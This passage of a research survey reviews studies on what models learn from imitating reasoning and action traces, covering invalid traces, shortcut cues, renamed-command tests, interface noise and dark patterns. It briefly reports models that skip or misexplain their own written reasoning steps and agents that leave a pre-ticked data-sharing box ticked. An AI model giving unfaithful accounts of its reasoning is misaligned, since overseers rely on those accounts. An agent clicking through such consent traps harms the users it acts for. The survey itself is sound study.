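Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar test on word problems from iGSM, a generator of artificial school mathematics. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut), and the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, or 21. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, also 21. The question is how many organs a salt marsh contains. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, so a manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14. The problem also gives the number of walruses in an estuary, which isn't needed for the answer.

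The generator stores which quantities each result depends on, so a checker can confirm that every step uses the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the requested quantity. If a model added the number of manatees instead of the number of glands to the number of ilea, it would get the right total because there are 21 manatees and 21 glands, but the checker would still reject the step.

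The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on problems that take up to 15 operations. As the test problems got longer, correct answers became less reliable evidence of a valid trace:

| Operations in the problem | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces had no fault that a reader could find without checking the problem. They parsed and their arithmetic was correct, but in nearly every case at least one step used the wrong inputs. A supervisor who checks only whether the working is internally consistent would miss these errors. Most of the other invalid traces didn't parse.

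Puduppully and colleagues then altered the training traces. They trained some models on swapped traces and others on traces in which only the words and symbols of the opening sentences were scrambled. The next table gives each model's accuracy. A model that always answers zero would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Average up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
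| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

No trace from the models trained on scrambled or swapped traces passed the checker, yet the models' accuracy varied widely. The checker rejects both a derivation with a garbled opening and a trace for a different problem, although the first still contains most of the useful results. Validity therefore can't measure how much a trace helps the model. With 30% of sentences scrambled, the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model without traces, so its partly unreadable text must have helped with the calculation.

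Accuracy with swapped traces averaged 82% but fell sharply as problems got longer. The model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15. At lengths beyond the training range, it did about as well as always answering zero.

The same study also found a shortcut in how models choose their steps. Ye and colleagues, who designed iGSM, had taken their models' short solutions as a sign of planning, because the models worked out only the quantities the question required. But in every training problem, the question is about the end of the chain, the one quantity that nothing else depends on, so a model that works out whatever leads to the end of the chain produces the same trace as one that works out what the question needs.

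Puduppully and colleagues separated the two rules by keeping the text of each problem and asking about a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers whose traces included unnecessary quantities rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities lay on the chain to the original question, so the model had partly learned the simpler rule. But around 90% or more of its correct traces included no unnecessary quantities, which would have been impossible if it always worked towards the end of the chain.

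Training also affects how concise the traces are. When every training trace worked out all the quantities in the problem, only 40% of the model's traces on 15-operation problems had no unnecessary calculations, compared with 99.9% after the usual training. A short, relevant trace may therefore reflect how the demonstrations were written more than the model's ability to identify which quantities are needed.

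### Whether the two studies agree

Both studies found correct answers after invalid traces, and in both the problem got worse outside the training range. Swapping in irrelevant traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3% in the mazes but lowered it from 87.6% to 81.7% in the word problems.

The results are compatible if the two tasks need different things from a trace. Qwen3-8B solved nearly all the Wilson mazes without writing a search, so a transformer can do that task internally, and an irrelevant trace might make this easier for a small network to learn. A word problem with 15 operations has a long chain of steps that depend on earlier results. A network with a fixed number of layers can compute only a limited number of such steps before answering, unless it can write results down and read them back. A swapped trace doesn't provide the results the network needs, which would explain why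 swapped traces did so badly on long word problems, although neither study tests this explanation directly.

The two studies also made their tests harder in different ways. The long word problems require longer calculations, while most of the unfamiliar mazes only change the layout. Valmeekam and colleagues did test longer searches, but reported those results only for correct traces. The maze results therefore don't show whether swapped traces would still work as well on longer problems, where correct traces mattered most in the word-problem study.

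The meaning of a trace sometimes matters. Correct traces gave the word-problem models most of their ability to solve problems beyond the training range, even though a growing share of their correct answers on those problems came with invalid traces.

### Efficient and inefficient searches

A trace can be correct in every step and still be hard to learn from. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find the path with the lowest total weight through layered graphs with weighted connections. Without traces, the transformers couldn't learn to solve the larger graphs.

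The efficient traces averaged 33 steps. They covered the graph one layer at a time, recording the lowest-cost route to each node before moving on. The inefficient traces averaged 58 steps. They followed a single route to its end, then backed up and tried another, often revising costs they had already worked out. Both kinds were correct and contained everything needed to find the lowest-cost route.

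The networks trained on inefficient traces did better on new graphs, even when both groups trained on the same total number of tokens, so that the inefficient group saw about a third fewer graphs. The gap was wider when both groups saw the same number of graphs. Extra length alone doesn't explain the advantage. When the researchers lengthened the efficient traces by writing every step twice, accuracy fell slightly. Traces that explored the graph in a random order were also longer than the efficient ones, and they gave the worst results of the three.

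Alberghi and colleagues think the difference comes from how predictable the next step is. In the inefficient search, a step usually extends the route in the step before it. In the efficient search, the order within a layer is random, so the network has to predict arbitrary choices. The networks were more confident of the next token in the inefficient traces. This is a correlation, but it fits behaviour cloning's objective, J(θ), which rewards predictable actions and has no term for efficiency.

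The evidence that the traces are valid is stronger here than in the mazes. When the networks found the right route, they usually wrote perfect traces. In some runs, the traces improved suddenly near the start of the second pass through the data. The share of steps that built on the best partial route so far rose from 50% to 98%, and the share with consistent costs rose from 33% to 97%. These networks had evidently learned much of the written method. The researchers did not change steps in the finished traces to test whether the answers changed too, so they didn't show directly that the networks relied on the traces.

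The method of choosing each token also affected the results, so a trainer who tested only one method might have wrongly blamed the demonstrations for poor performance. A network trained on traces that repeated steps at random got stuck in loops when it always chose the most likely next token. It averaged 231 steps and found the best route 18% of the time. When it instead sampled tokens according to its predicted probabilities, it averaged 74 steps and succeeded 81% of the time.

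### Wrong content and disordered steps

The small sets of model-written solutions in *s1* and *LIMO* left open whether such examples teach a way of working or only a style. To find out, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered solutions of this kind in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 long solutions written by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Some versions of the data had wrong content, such as random digits. Others changed the order or completeness of the steps but kept the final write-up intact. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

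| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5 |
| Unrelated steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters and that the content of its steps has minimal impact. Their results support the greater importance of structure, since shuffling the steps eliminated the benefit of training and wrong final answers did not. "Minimal" is harder to defend, because changes to content also had large effects. Training on correct solutions improved the model by 9.6 points. Wrong answers reduced that gain by 3.2 points, or a third, and replacing 70% of the digits reduced it by nearly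 half. With all the digits replaced, the model lost even the ability it had before training.

The two kinds of damage also can't be compared on a common scale. Shuffling a third of the steps left accuracy at 62.3%, about the same as replacing 70% of the digits. And a solution with a wrong final answer may contain mostly correct steps.

The pretrained model probably tolerated faulty steps partly because it could already do arithmetic. Training on a line like "1 + 1 = 3" was unlikely to change that as long as other lines were right. A network trained from scratch has no such prior knowledge. Because the pretrained model already knew arithmetic, this experiment gives little information about whether a model could learn a new procedure from faulty steps.

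A model can pick up the style of reasoning traces without becoming more accurate. After training on solutions with 67% of the steps deleted, the model used phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy was lower than before training. When all the sentences containing such phrases were removed from the training solutions, accuracy was still 63.0%. This suggests that the phrases alone don't improve accuracy, and that most of the improvement from training on intact solutions doesn't depend on them.

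### Misleading cues in correct traces

Correct, orderly traces can still contain a cue that reveals the answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, planted such cues in traces of a program that evaluates expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For example, the program evaluates add(square(double(2)), 1) by doubling 2 to get 4, squaring 4 to get 6 (the last digit of 16), and adding 1 to get 7. The trace records each call and its result.

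In one experiment, a value deep inside the trace always equalled the final answer during training, so a model could copy that value without evaluating the rest. The model's accuracy was 100% on training-like problems. When the researchers broke the link between the value and the answer, accuracy fell to 7.0%, and 92.7% of the model's answers matched the planted value. Another cue, whether the answer appeared at an odd or even position in the trace, was unrelated to the calculation, but the model followed it 90.3% of the time.

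Across all six cues the researchers tried, models were at least 99.7% accurate under training conditions and at most 14.7% accurate afterwards. Between 69.7% and 99.3% of their answers agreed with the cue. This agreement is more informative than a drop in accuracy alone because it identifies the rule behind the errors. However, the cues held without exception during training, whereas real demonstrations usually include some counterexamples.

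Yang and colleagues explain the result by a preference for simple rules. Suppose a learner always picks the rule with the shortest description that fits its data. If that rule takes b bits to describe and there are n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule of 1,000 bits has an error rate of at most about 0.7%. For a copying rule of 100 bits that fits the same data, the limit is about 0.07%. The shortcut gets the better guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't cover problems where the cue no longer works. Real networks don't search for the shortest rule, so the argument shows why they might learn a shortcut but doesn't prove that they will.

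To address this, the researchers hid the irrelevant parts of the trace. They trained a second model of the same design that read only its current subproblem and the results of the others. This model still got 86.0% to 99.7% of problems right after they broke the cues. On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times the maximum training length, it got 99.3% right, compared with 24.5% for the ordinary model. Hiding text from the model is similar to covering the dashboard in de Haan and colleagues' driving example, and the trainer again has to know which information the intended procedure uses. A program's calls mark where each subproblem begins and ends, but browsing traces usually have no such marks.

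Cues can also affect whether a model uses the steps it writes. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies small models that calculate (a − b) × c by writing d = a − b and then d × c, taking remainders after division by 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so the model can answer without using the first step. The study used interventions to measure how much models depended on that step, and found that they bypassed it more often when c had an easy value like this. The same model may therefore use a written step on one problem and not on another, even though both traces can be valid. Studies of model internals have also found models giving incorrect explanations of how they did arithmetic.

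Agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL) can also learn shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an irrelevant marker accompanied the factual questions during RL training. When the same marker appeared on mathematics problems, the agents made more unnecessary searches. A marker on the mathematics problems had almost no such effect on their use of code.

### Search traces that taught a usable method

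A model may still be able to learn a procedure from its trace. Several projects have trained models on the intermediate steps of a search and found that the models handled new situations better. Mengjiao Yang, Dale Schuurmans and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) that many demonstrators are planning programs. Ordinary behaviour cloning trains a model only on the planner's final action. Procedure cloning also trains the model to predict the planner's intermediate results, in order, before it predicts the action. In use, the model generates those results itself, without the planner.

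Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues tested this on navigation, robot manipulation and games. They report that it generalised much better to new layouts than other improvements on behaviour cloning did. A policy that had memorised actions for familiar layouts would probably fail this test, so the result is good evidence that the intermediate steps help a model learn something more general. It doesn't show that every generated step was valid. The method's main drawback is that it is slower, because the model has to write out the procedure before each action.

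Two 2024 projects, *Stream of Search* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues) and Searchformer (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues), trained transformers from scratch to write out their search as text. The training data included the parts of each search that led nowhere. Searchformer used A* traces, and Valmeekam and colleagues adopted its trace format. Alberghi and colleagues credit this work with showing that such traces let a model learn from fewer examples.

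When Valmeekam and colleagues ran their checker on the original Searchformer models, which ranged from 15 million to 175 million parameters, they found many correct plans after invalid traces. Fewer than 1% of the training examples contained a faulty trace, so errors in the demonstrations are unlikely to be the cause. The models had learned to solve mazes with the help of written search, but not to reproduce A* reliably. That may be good enough for someone who only needs a path through the maze, but it is a problem for someone who wants to audit the search or rely on it in a larger maze.

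These methods also depend on having a program as the demonstrator. A* uses the open list in its trace to choose its next cell, whereas a person writing out a solution leaves out whatever seems obvious and may not know how they noticed the right product on a page. *Thought Cloning* (2023) proposes training agents on recordings of people who think aloud while they act. Its agents learned to imitate both thoughts and actions in BabyAI, a simulated world with written instructions, and did better than behaviour cloning, including on unfamiliar tasks. But the thoughts in that experiment were synthetic, so it does not show how well the method would work with what people say when they think aloud.

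## Tests that change the interface after training

Altering the traces shows which parts of them a model can learn without. Another kind of test takes a trained model, changes the interface without changing the task, and checks whether the model still works. If the command "click" is renamed "press", a shopping agent that uses the command because it has read what it does should manage equally well, but one that has only learned that "click" tends to follow a page of results may do worse.

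### Renaming the commands

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, ran this test in 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. The environments include a text-based household (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld), databases, word games and WebShop, the simulated shop built by Yao and colleagues.

The researchers put a small program between the agent and each environment. It replaces the command names in everything the agent reads and translates the agent's commands back to the original names before passing them on, so the tasks and the effects of the commands stay the same. In one version the new names are synonyms, such as "press" for "click" and "find" for "search". In the other they are meaningless labels such as z1 and z2. Both versions keep the descriptions of what each command does. If the agent uses an old name,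 it gets an error message.

The traces in this study came from stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, not from people. The AgentLM models, built on Meta's Llama 2, and a similar model called Agent-FLAN learned from AgentBench traces. For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues did the fine-tuning themselves, using Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, and tested each model before and after.

The largest losses were in AgentBench's version of WebShop, where a purchase scores between 0 and 100 depending on how well it fits the request:

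| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

AgentLM-14b beats every GPT model in the table when the shop's actions are called "search" and "click". Renaming them "query" and "select" cuts its score by more than 90% but raises GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's improvement shows that the renamed shop was still usable, so AgentLM-14b's original score must have depended heavily on the familiar wording.

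The column of meaningless labels is harder to interpret because GPT-5-mini, which was not trained on these traces, also collapsed when the commands became z1 and z2. Training on traces is therefore not the only possible cause of failure on this test. The synonyms give a cleaner comparison because all three GPT models handled them. AgentBench's results also don't include the original Llama 2 models, without the traces, for comparison. If those models also did badly with the new names, the fine-tuning would have added a skill that worked only with the old names, but it wouldn't have made the models worse at reading new ones.

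### Old commands after error messages

In two runs from AgentGym, trained agents kept using old commands after receiving the new ones. One agent had to find a men's dress shirt in a version of the shop that accepted only "find" and "press". It tried to click on an option, and the shop's reply was to use "press" instead, but the agent's next command was another click. In the simulated household, an agent kept writing "go to" after receiving an instruction to write "navigate to".

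Gu and colleagues counted how often models used old command names throughout AgentGym. In SciWorld with synonyms, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B used an old name 3.9 times per task on average, up from 0.03 before fine-tuning. For the smaller Gemma3-4b, the count rose from 0.15 to 13.2. Gemma3-4b's results in AgentGym's version of WebShop link these errors to the loss of performance. With synonyms, it used old names about four times per task and its score fell from 85.8 to 50.6. With meaningless labels, it almost never used an old name and scored 75.0. Perhaps "press" is similar enough to "click" to prompt the model to use the old name, whereas a label like z2 can only be understood from its description.

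A model can also use old names because it learned them in earlier training. On a database task, the agent had to mark its answer as SQL code. When synonyms replaced the interface's original names, Gemma3-4b used the old marker 6.9 times per task before any training on traces, and only 0.4 times afterwards. The usual SQL marker is common in public code, so the model had probably learned it during pretraining.

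### What newer models kept

The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B did far better in the shop than AgentLM-14b. It scored 9.61 before training on traces and 88.88 afterwards, and it still scored 83.97 and 81.82 on the two versions with renamed commands. The next table compares its results in five AgentGym environments, with the two renamed versions averaged.

| Environment | Before, original names | Before, renamed | After, original names | After, renamed |
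|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 9.6 | 9.6 | 88.9 | 82.9 |
| SciWorld | 54.6 | 50.8 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| ALFWorld | 50.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.0 |
| Maze | 100 | 100 | 32 | 22 |
| Wordle | 100 | 98 | 32 | 26 |

In the shop, training raised the score by 79 points with the original names and by 73 with new ones, so about 93% of the gain carried over. The model must have learned more than a fixed sequence of command names. In SciWorld, only about a third of the gain carried over (9 points out of 27). In ALFWorld, training helped a little with the original names, but with new names the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Gu and colleagues call this pattern partial transfer, meaning training teaches some real skill along with some dependence on the interface. That description fits the shop and SciWorld results well, but the balance between the two varies a lot between environments.

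In Maze and Wordle, training hurt Qwen3-14B even under the original names. Its successes fell from 25 of 25 test tasks to 8 in each, which a dependence on names can't explain. The model may have begun to imitate the traces' short reasoning and stopped using its own longer reasoning, which would matter more in a puzzle than in a shopping task. An ordinary before-and-after test is enough to find this problem if it includes tasks the model could already do.

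AgentLM-14b and Qwen3-14B differ in their training data and tests as well as their age. AgentBench supplied 351 shopping traces and AgentGym 3,930, and the commands in the two shops were renamed with different synonyms. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model learns what commands mean when it has many traces and few commands to learn, and memorises their names when it has few traces and many commands. The results from the two shops fit this idea, as do those from SciWorld, which has 26 commands. AgentGym's weather environment fits less well. It has 19 commands and only 311 traces, but the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B lost no more from renaming there than the model without fine-tuning did. However, the environment has only 20 test tasks, so a single task changes the score by 5 points.

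### Measuring the preference for old names

A drop in score doesn't show whether the agent preferred the old names or failed in some other way. Gu and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which each command had both its old name and a synonym, and either one worked. They summarised the agent's choices over K tasks with a measure called Interface Reliance (IR):

IR = exp( (1/K) Σ log[ (n_old + α) / (n_new + α) ] )

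For each task, n_old and n_new are the numbers of times the agent used the old and new names. The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. The formula takes the geometric mean of the per-task ratios.

Suppose an agent uses "click" seven times and "press" once in its first task. The ratio is (7 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 4. In its second task it uses each name three times, for a ratio of 1. The IR is the square root of 4 × 1, or 2. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and values above 1 mean a preference for the old names. Because an agent might favour whichever names come first, the researchers ran every test twice, once with the old names listed first and once with the synonyms first.

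They chose the geometric mean because agents tend to stick with one name for a whole task, so a single long task can dominate an ordinary average. In some tasks GPT-3.5 used 20 old names and no new ones (a ratio of 21), and in others it used one new name and no old ones (a ratio of 0.5). For one task of each kind, the ordinary average is 10.75 and the geometric mean is about 3.2.

In SciWorld, training on traces raised Qwen3-14B's IR from 0.79 to 3.94 and Gemma3-4b's from 0.88 to 7.69. The highest value was 15.5, for an AgentLM model in AgentBench's household environment. That test offered alternatives for the headings "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which mark the parts of each reply, so the value measures attachment to a format more than to the names of actions. It also depends on α, and would be 29.8 with α = 0.5 and 8.3 with α = 2, so 15.5 does not mean "15 times as often". Changing α hardly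 affects the ranking of models.

In AgentBench's WebShop, the same AgentLM model had an IR of 1.00, although its score fell sharply when the commands were renamed. (The model is listed as AgentLM-14b in the score table and AgentLM-13b in the reliance table.) The two results are compatible because IR measures which name an agent chooses when both work and both are in its instructions, while the renaming test measures whether it can do the task without the old name.

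Because the IR is an average, it can also equal 1 for an agent with strong habits. If an agent uses only "click" five times in one task and only "select" five times in the next, the ratios are 6 and 1/6 and the IR is exactly 1. An agent that always uses the names listed first would get the same result once the two runs are combined. An agent that never issues a valid command also gets 1, since (0 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 1.

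AgentLM-14b's collapse may therefore have had a cause other than a preference for the word "click". The counts of old commands cover only AgentGym, and an example from AgentBench's database environment shows that agents can fail in other ways. When asked how many medals the United States had won, an agent answered with the column heading "Total" without querying the table, then made up further questions and answers. The unfamiliar prompt may have disrupted the agent's replies as a whole.

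### Reliance during training

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on AgentBench traces for eight passes through the data and tested it after each pass to see when the dependence develops. In the database environment, its score with the original names rose early while its score with new names fell, and IR went up. With more training, the scores with new names recovered and IR fell slightly. The recovery was weaker on operating-system tasks. In SciWorld, a large gap between scores with the original and new names remained through all eight passes for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4b.

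This is a problem for the common practice of saving a model after each training pass and keeping the one with the best test score. If the test uses only the original names, it shows the early improvement in the database environment but not the model's declining ability to handle new names. Gu and colleagues' main results for AgentGym come from their standard recipe of a single pass, so longer training might have reduced the dependence in some environments, though probably not in SciWorld.

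### What the loss means in use

A change of interface reduces reliability in proportion to how often users meet it. If a share p of uses involves renamed commands, the expected score is

(1 − p) × (score with original names) + p × (score with new names)

AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the original interface names and an average of 3.76 with new ones. If the interface is renamed in 20% of uses, the model's expected score is 0.8 × 61.2 + 0.2 × 3.76, or about 49.7, which is 11.5 points lower. The original test doesn't measure this loss because all its tasks use the old names. Under the same assumption, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B loses about 1.2 points, from 88.9 to 87.7.

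The best choice of model can also depend on how often the names are new. GPT-3.5 scores 15 points lower than AgentLM-14b with the original names, but its average score would be higher if more than about 23% of uses involved new names.

The 20% is only an illustration. A developer who writes an agent's commands can keep "click" forever. Names change more often when an agent uses tools that other companies maintain, and then the change usually reaches every user at once. If an agent depends on a single shop, its operator would see the average score drop from about 61 to about 4 overnight, and would never see an average of 50. The expected score is therefore a better description of many users spread over many shops than of any one user.

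### Reordered instructions and demonstrated corrections

Even smaller changes than renaming can make an agent fail. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) give an example in which Agent-FLAN completed a household task but failed after they had only reordered the descriptions of the available actions. They also found that agents trained on traces tend to repeat a mistake for many steps, regardless of feedback from the environment. They conclude that such training makes models memorise pairs of observations and actions.

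Agent-FLAN's losses in Gu and colleagues' study look less severe partly because its original scores in three of AgentBench's six environments were only 0, 2.5 and 6.25, which left little room to fall. It lost little or nothing on average in those three and two others, but in the shopping environment it lost most of its original score of 46.1.

Fu and colleagues address this problem by demonstrating mistakes and how to correct them. GPT-4o generated a wide range of small worlds, then acted as both the player and the referee who describes the results. Each trace had to contain at least two errors that the player later corrected. Fu and colleagues left the mistaken turns out of the training objective, as Wang and colleagues did with desktop traces, so the errors appear in the training data but the model doesn't learn to make them.

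The comparison below gives success rates after training on 8,000 examples. None of the five test environments was in the training data.

| Training | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shown, corrections imitated | 48.5 | 37.1 | 7.7 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| Errors shown, corrections not imitated | 40.3 | 34.8 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| New traces without errors or corrections | 49.3 | 30.4 | 5.5 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
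| Errors and corrections both imitated | 29.9 | 23.2 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

Imitating the errors produced the lowest score in every environment except Jericho. Removing errors and corrections from the traces lowered the score in four environments and made no real difference in ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues' desktop experiments lacked this comparison, and their imperfect traces also came with longer reasoning. These results come from text games and machine-written mistakes, and some of the differences are small.

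With the full training set, the refined 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved 14.4% of SciWorld's tasks, compared with 1.1% for a version trained on Agent-FLAN's data. In ALFWorld, the refined model solved 44.8% of tasks and the Agent-FLAN version solved 67.2%, but the Agent-FLAN version had been trained on that environment. Fu and colleagues also report that refinement training made models more robust to small changes in the action descriptions.

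How the refined model compared with Meta's general-purpose versions of Llama 3, which had much broader training, depended on size. At 8 billion parameters, the refined model had a higher success rate than Meta's version in every environment except BabyAI. At 70 billion, Meta's version matched the refined model in ALFWorld and beat it in the other four environments, with 42.2% against 17.7% in SciWorld. Corrections improve a set of traces, but training on them may not match a large general-purpose model.

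### Interface noise and current agents

Real interfaces change in messier ways than renamed commands. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added 42 kinds of disturbance to web pages and Android apps, including overlays, incoming calls, fake search bars and misleading titles. It tested seven agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its view of the screen and carries out its actions. Six ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, both recent models. An agent passed a task if it succeeded at least once in three attempts of up to ten steps each.

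Every agent did worse with the disturbances. The best web agent's score fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and the worst agent's from 31.3% to 17.9%. Two mobile agents each passed 14 of 35 tasks under clean conditions, but with disturbances one passed nine and the other three. Safety also declined, with Claude's agent avoiding unsafe actions in 98.6% of clean runs and 78.6% of disturbed ones.

Changes to timing, such as delays and interruptions, reduced success the most, by 35% of its original level. Purely visual changes reduced it by 16%. Visual changes would probably do more harm than timing changes to an agent that depended on the exact appearance of a page, so these agents don't seem to rely mainly on memorised layouts.

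Even when agents completed a task both with and without the disturbance, they took very different steps. Turning one sequence of steps into the other required, on average, a number of edits equal to 81% of the length of the undisturbed sequence. Some of this difference would occur without the disturbance, since Wang and colleagues found that an agent's route can vary between nearly identical runs. Comparing two undisturbed runs of the same agent would provide a baseline for measuring how much the disturbance adds.

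Longer tasks seem to make the problem worse, as one would expect if errors accumulate. *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that phone agents succeeded on more than 91% of disturbed tasks with fewer than five steps, but only about half of those with more than 15. Longer tasks are also harder without any disturbance, so this decline has more than one cause.

These results can't be attributed to imitation alone, because developers train models like GPT-5.5 in several stages and don't publish the details. The mobile results also show that training isn't the only source of fragility. Both agents used the same model and did equally well on clean tasks, so the gap between nine and three passes must have come from the frameworks or from chance. Wu and colleagues treat their observations about which designs cope best as exploratory, because the frameworks differ in many ways at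 once.

### Clicks without the reasons for caution

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents and 22 people on 16 "dark patterns", which are misleading interface designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make. In one, the box for consenting to data sharing is already ticked.

All four agents that combined a general model with browser software left the box ticked, although two of them, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, mentioned it in their reasoning. OpenAI's Operator and Claude's computer-use agent stopped to ask the user. All six agents avoided some other tricks, such as false urgency, but usually showed no sign of recognising them. GPT-4o avoided one emotional appeal by chance, because it was "selecting the first item with a reasonable price", which is close to the rule of clicking the first result.

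Tang and colleagues argue that part of the problem lies in the demonstrations. A careful person might hesitate over odd wording or scroll down to check the small print. Recordings rarely capture such moments, so a model trained on them learns to click through without learning why someone might stop. The blackout-shades trace has the same kind of gap, because it includes a second search without the reason for it. Some traces, such as those of Nakano and colleagues, do record scrolling, but a scroll looks the same whether the person is checking the terms or looking for the next button.

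This argument is plausible, but the study did not test it, because Tang and colleagues trained no models. They also blame training goals that reward finishing the task and tests that don't measure how an agent finishes it. Another difficulty is that participants working alone avoided the ticked box only a third of the time. A model that imitated them perfectly would usually leave it ticked too, and adding their reasons to the traces would mostly record why they missed it, so a trainer who wanted to teach caution would need cautious demonstrators.

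### Separating imitation from other causes

Agents can also favour familiar tools after other kinds of training. *ToolAnchor* (2026) describes a text-research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, that received three new tools for working with images. Two general models readily used the new tools on the same questions, but Tongyi mostly kept to its old tools. The comparison shows that specialised training can make an agent less flexible, but not which part of the training is responsible. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), an agent trained by RL chose tools whose names suggested efficiency even when the descriptions listed a higher cost. It relied on the ordinary meaning of the names rather than on names it had learned in training, but RL evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent reads the descriptions.

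A controlled experiment could compare copies of one model. The first would get no further training, the second would imitate traces with fixed command names, and the third would learn by RL in the same environments with the same names. The experiment would then test each copy on the same tasks with the old names and with new ones. If the copies scored similarly with the old names but the imitating copy's score dropped most with the new ones, imitation would be the likely cause. If the RL copy's score dropped just as much, the cause would more likely be long practice with a single interface. A fourth copy could imitate traces with varied names, to show whether imitation causes the dependence even without fixed names. Each copy would need several training runs because chance can change what a model learns.

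Gu and colleagues' AgentGym experiments compared an untrained Qwen3-14B with a copy trained on traces. In SciWorld, renaming parts of the interface lowered the untrained model's score by 3.8 points and the trained model's by 21.2, so training on traces increased the drop by about 17 points. The experiments didn't include a copy trained with RL, so we can't tell whether RL would have increased the drop as much.

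Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, came close to supplying that comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by SFT and by RL, with similar amounts of computation, until both versions stopped improving in an unchanged environment of simple map searches and calculations. Their tests went further than renaming tools. In one, a tool kept its familiar name but its new description forbade using it, so an agent that called it anyway must have followed the name. In another, a tool that used to multiply a value by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1.

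Both versions got worse. The SFT version tended to depend on memorised names and sequences of steps, while the RL version followed the meaning of the descriptions better but often failed to recognise when a task had no solution. This supports the view that imitation contributes to the dependence on names, at least in one small model on synthetic tasks. A version trained to imitate recordings of people is still needed to test whether human traces, with their more varied routes, produce the same dependence.

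## Comparisons of imitation with reinforcement learning and corrected demonstrations

Lv and colleagues found that a model trained by imitation depended more on familiar tool names than one trained by reinforcement learning. The cause might be imitation itself, or the demonstrations might have been too uniform. If the demonstrations were the problem, a trainer could keep using imitation but with more varied demonstrations. Researchers disagree about which explanation is right.

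### Sutton's objection and Patel's reply

Richard Sutton, a founder of RL who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a language model's training data as "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". He argued that a model can learn from this what a person would say, but not what will happen next, and that it has no goal by which to judge an action right or wrong. An RL agent can check its beliefs because it acts, sees the result and receives a reward. Sutton doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world.

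Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable first idea of how to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and RL can build on those. He compared this to seal hunting in the Arctic, which young hunters learn by copying their elders because nobody could work it out alone. Sutton accepted the example but called such imitation a small addition to trial and error. He agreed that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been, because researchers get locked into it and more scalable methods overtake them. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel still expected language models to reach human-level intelligence first, but thought the systems they go on to build would almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

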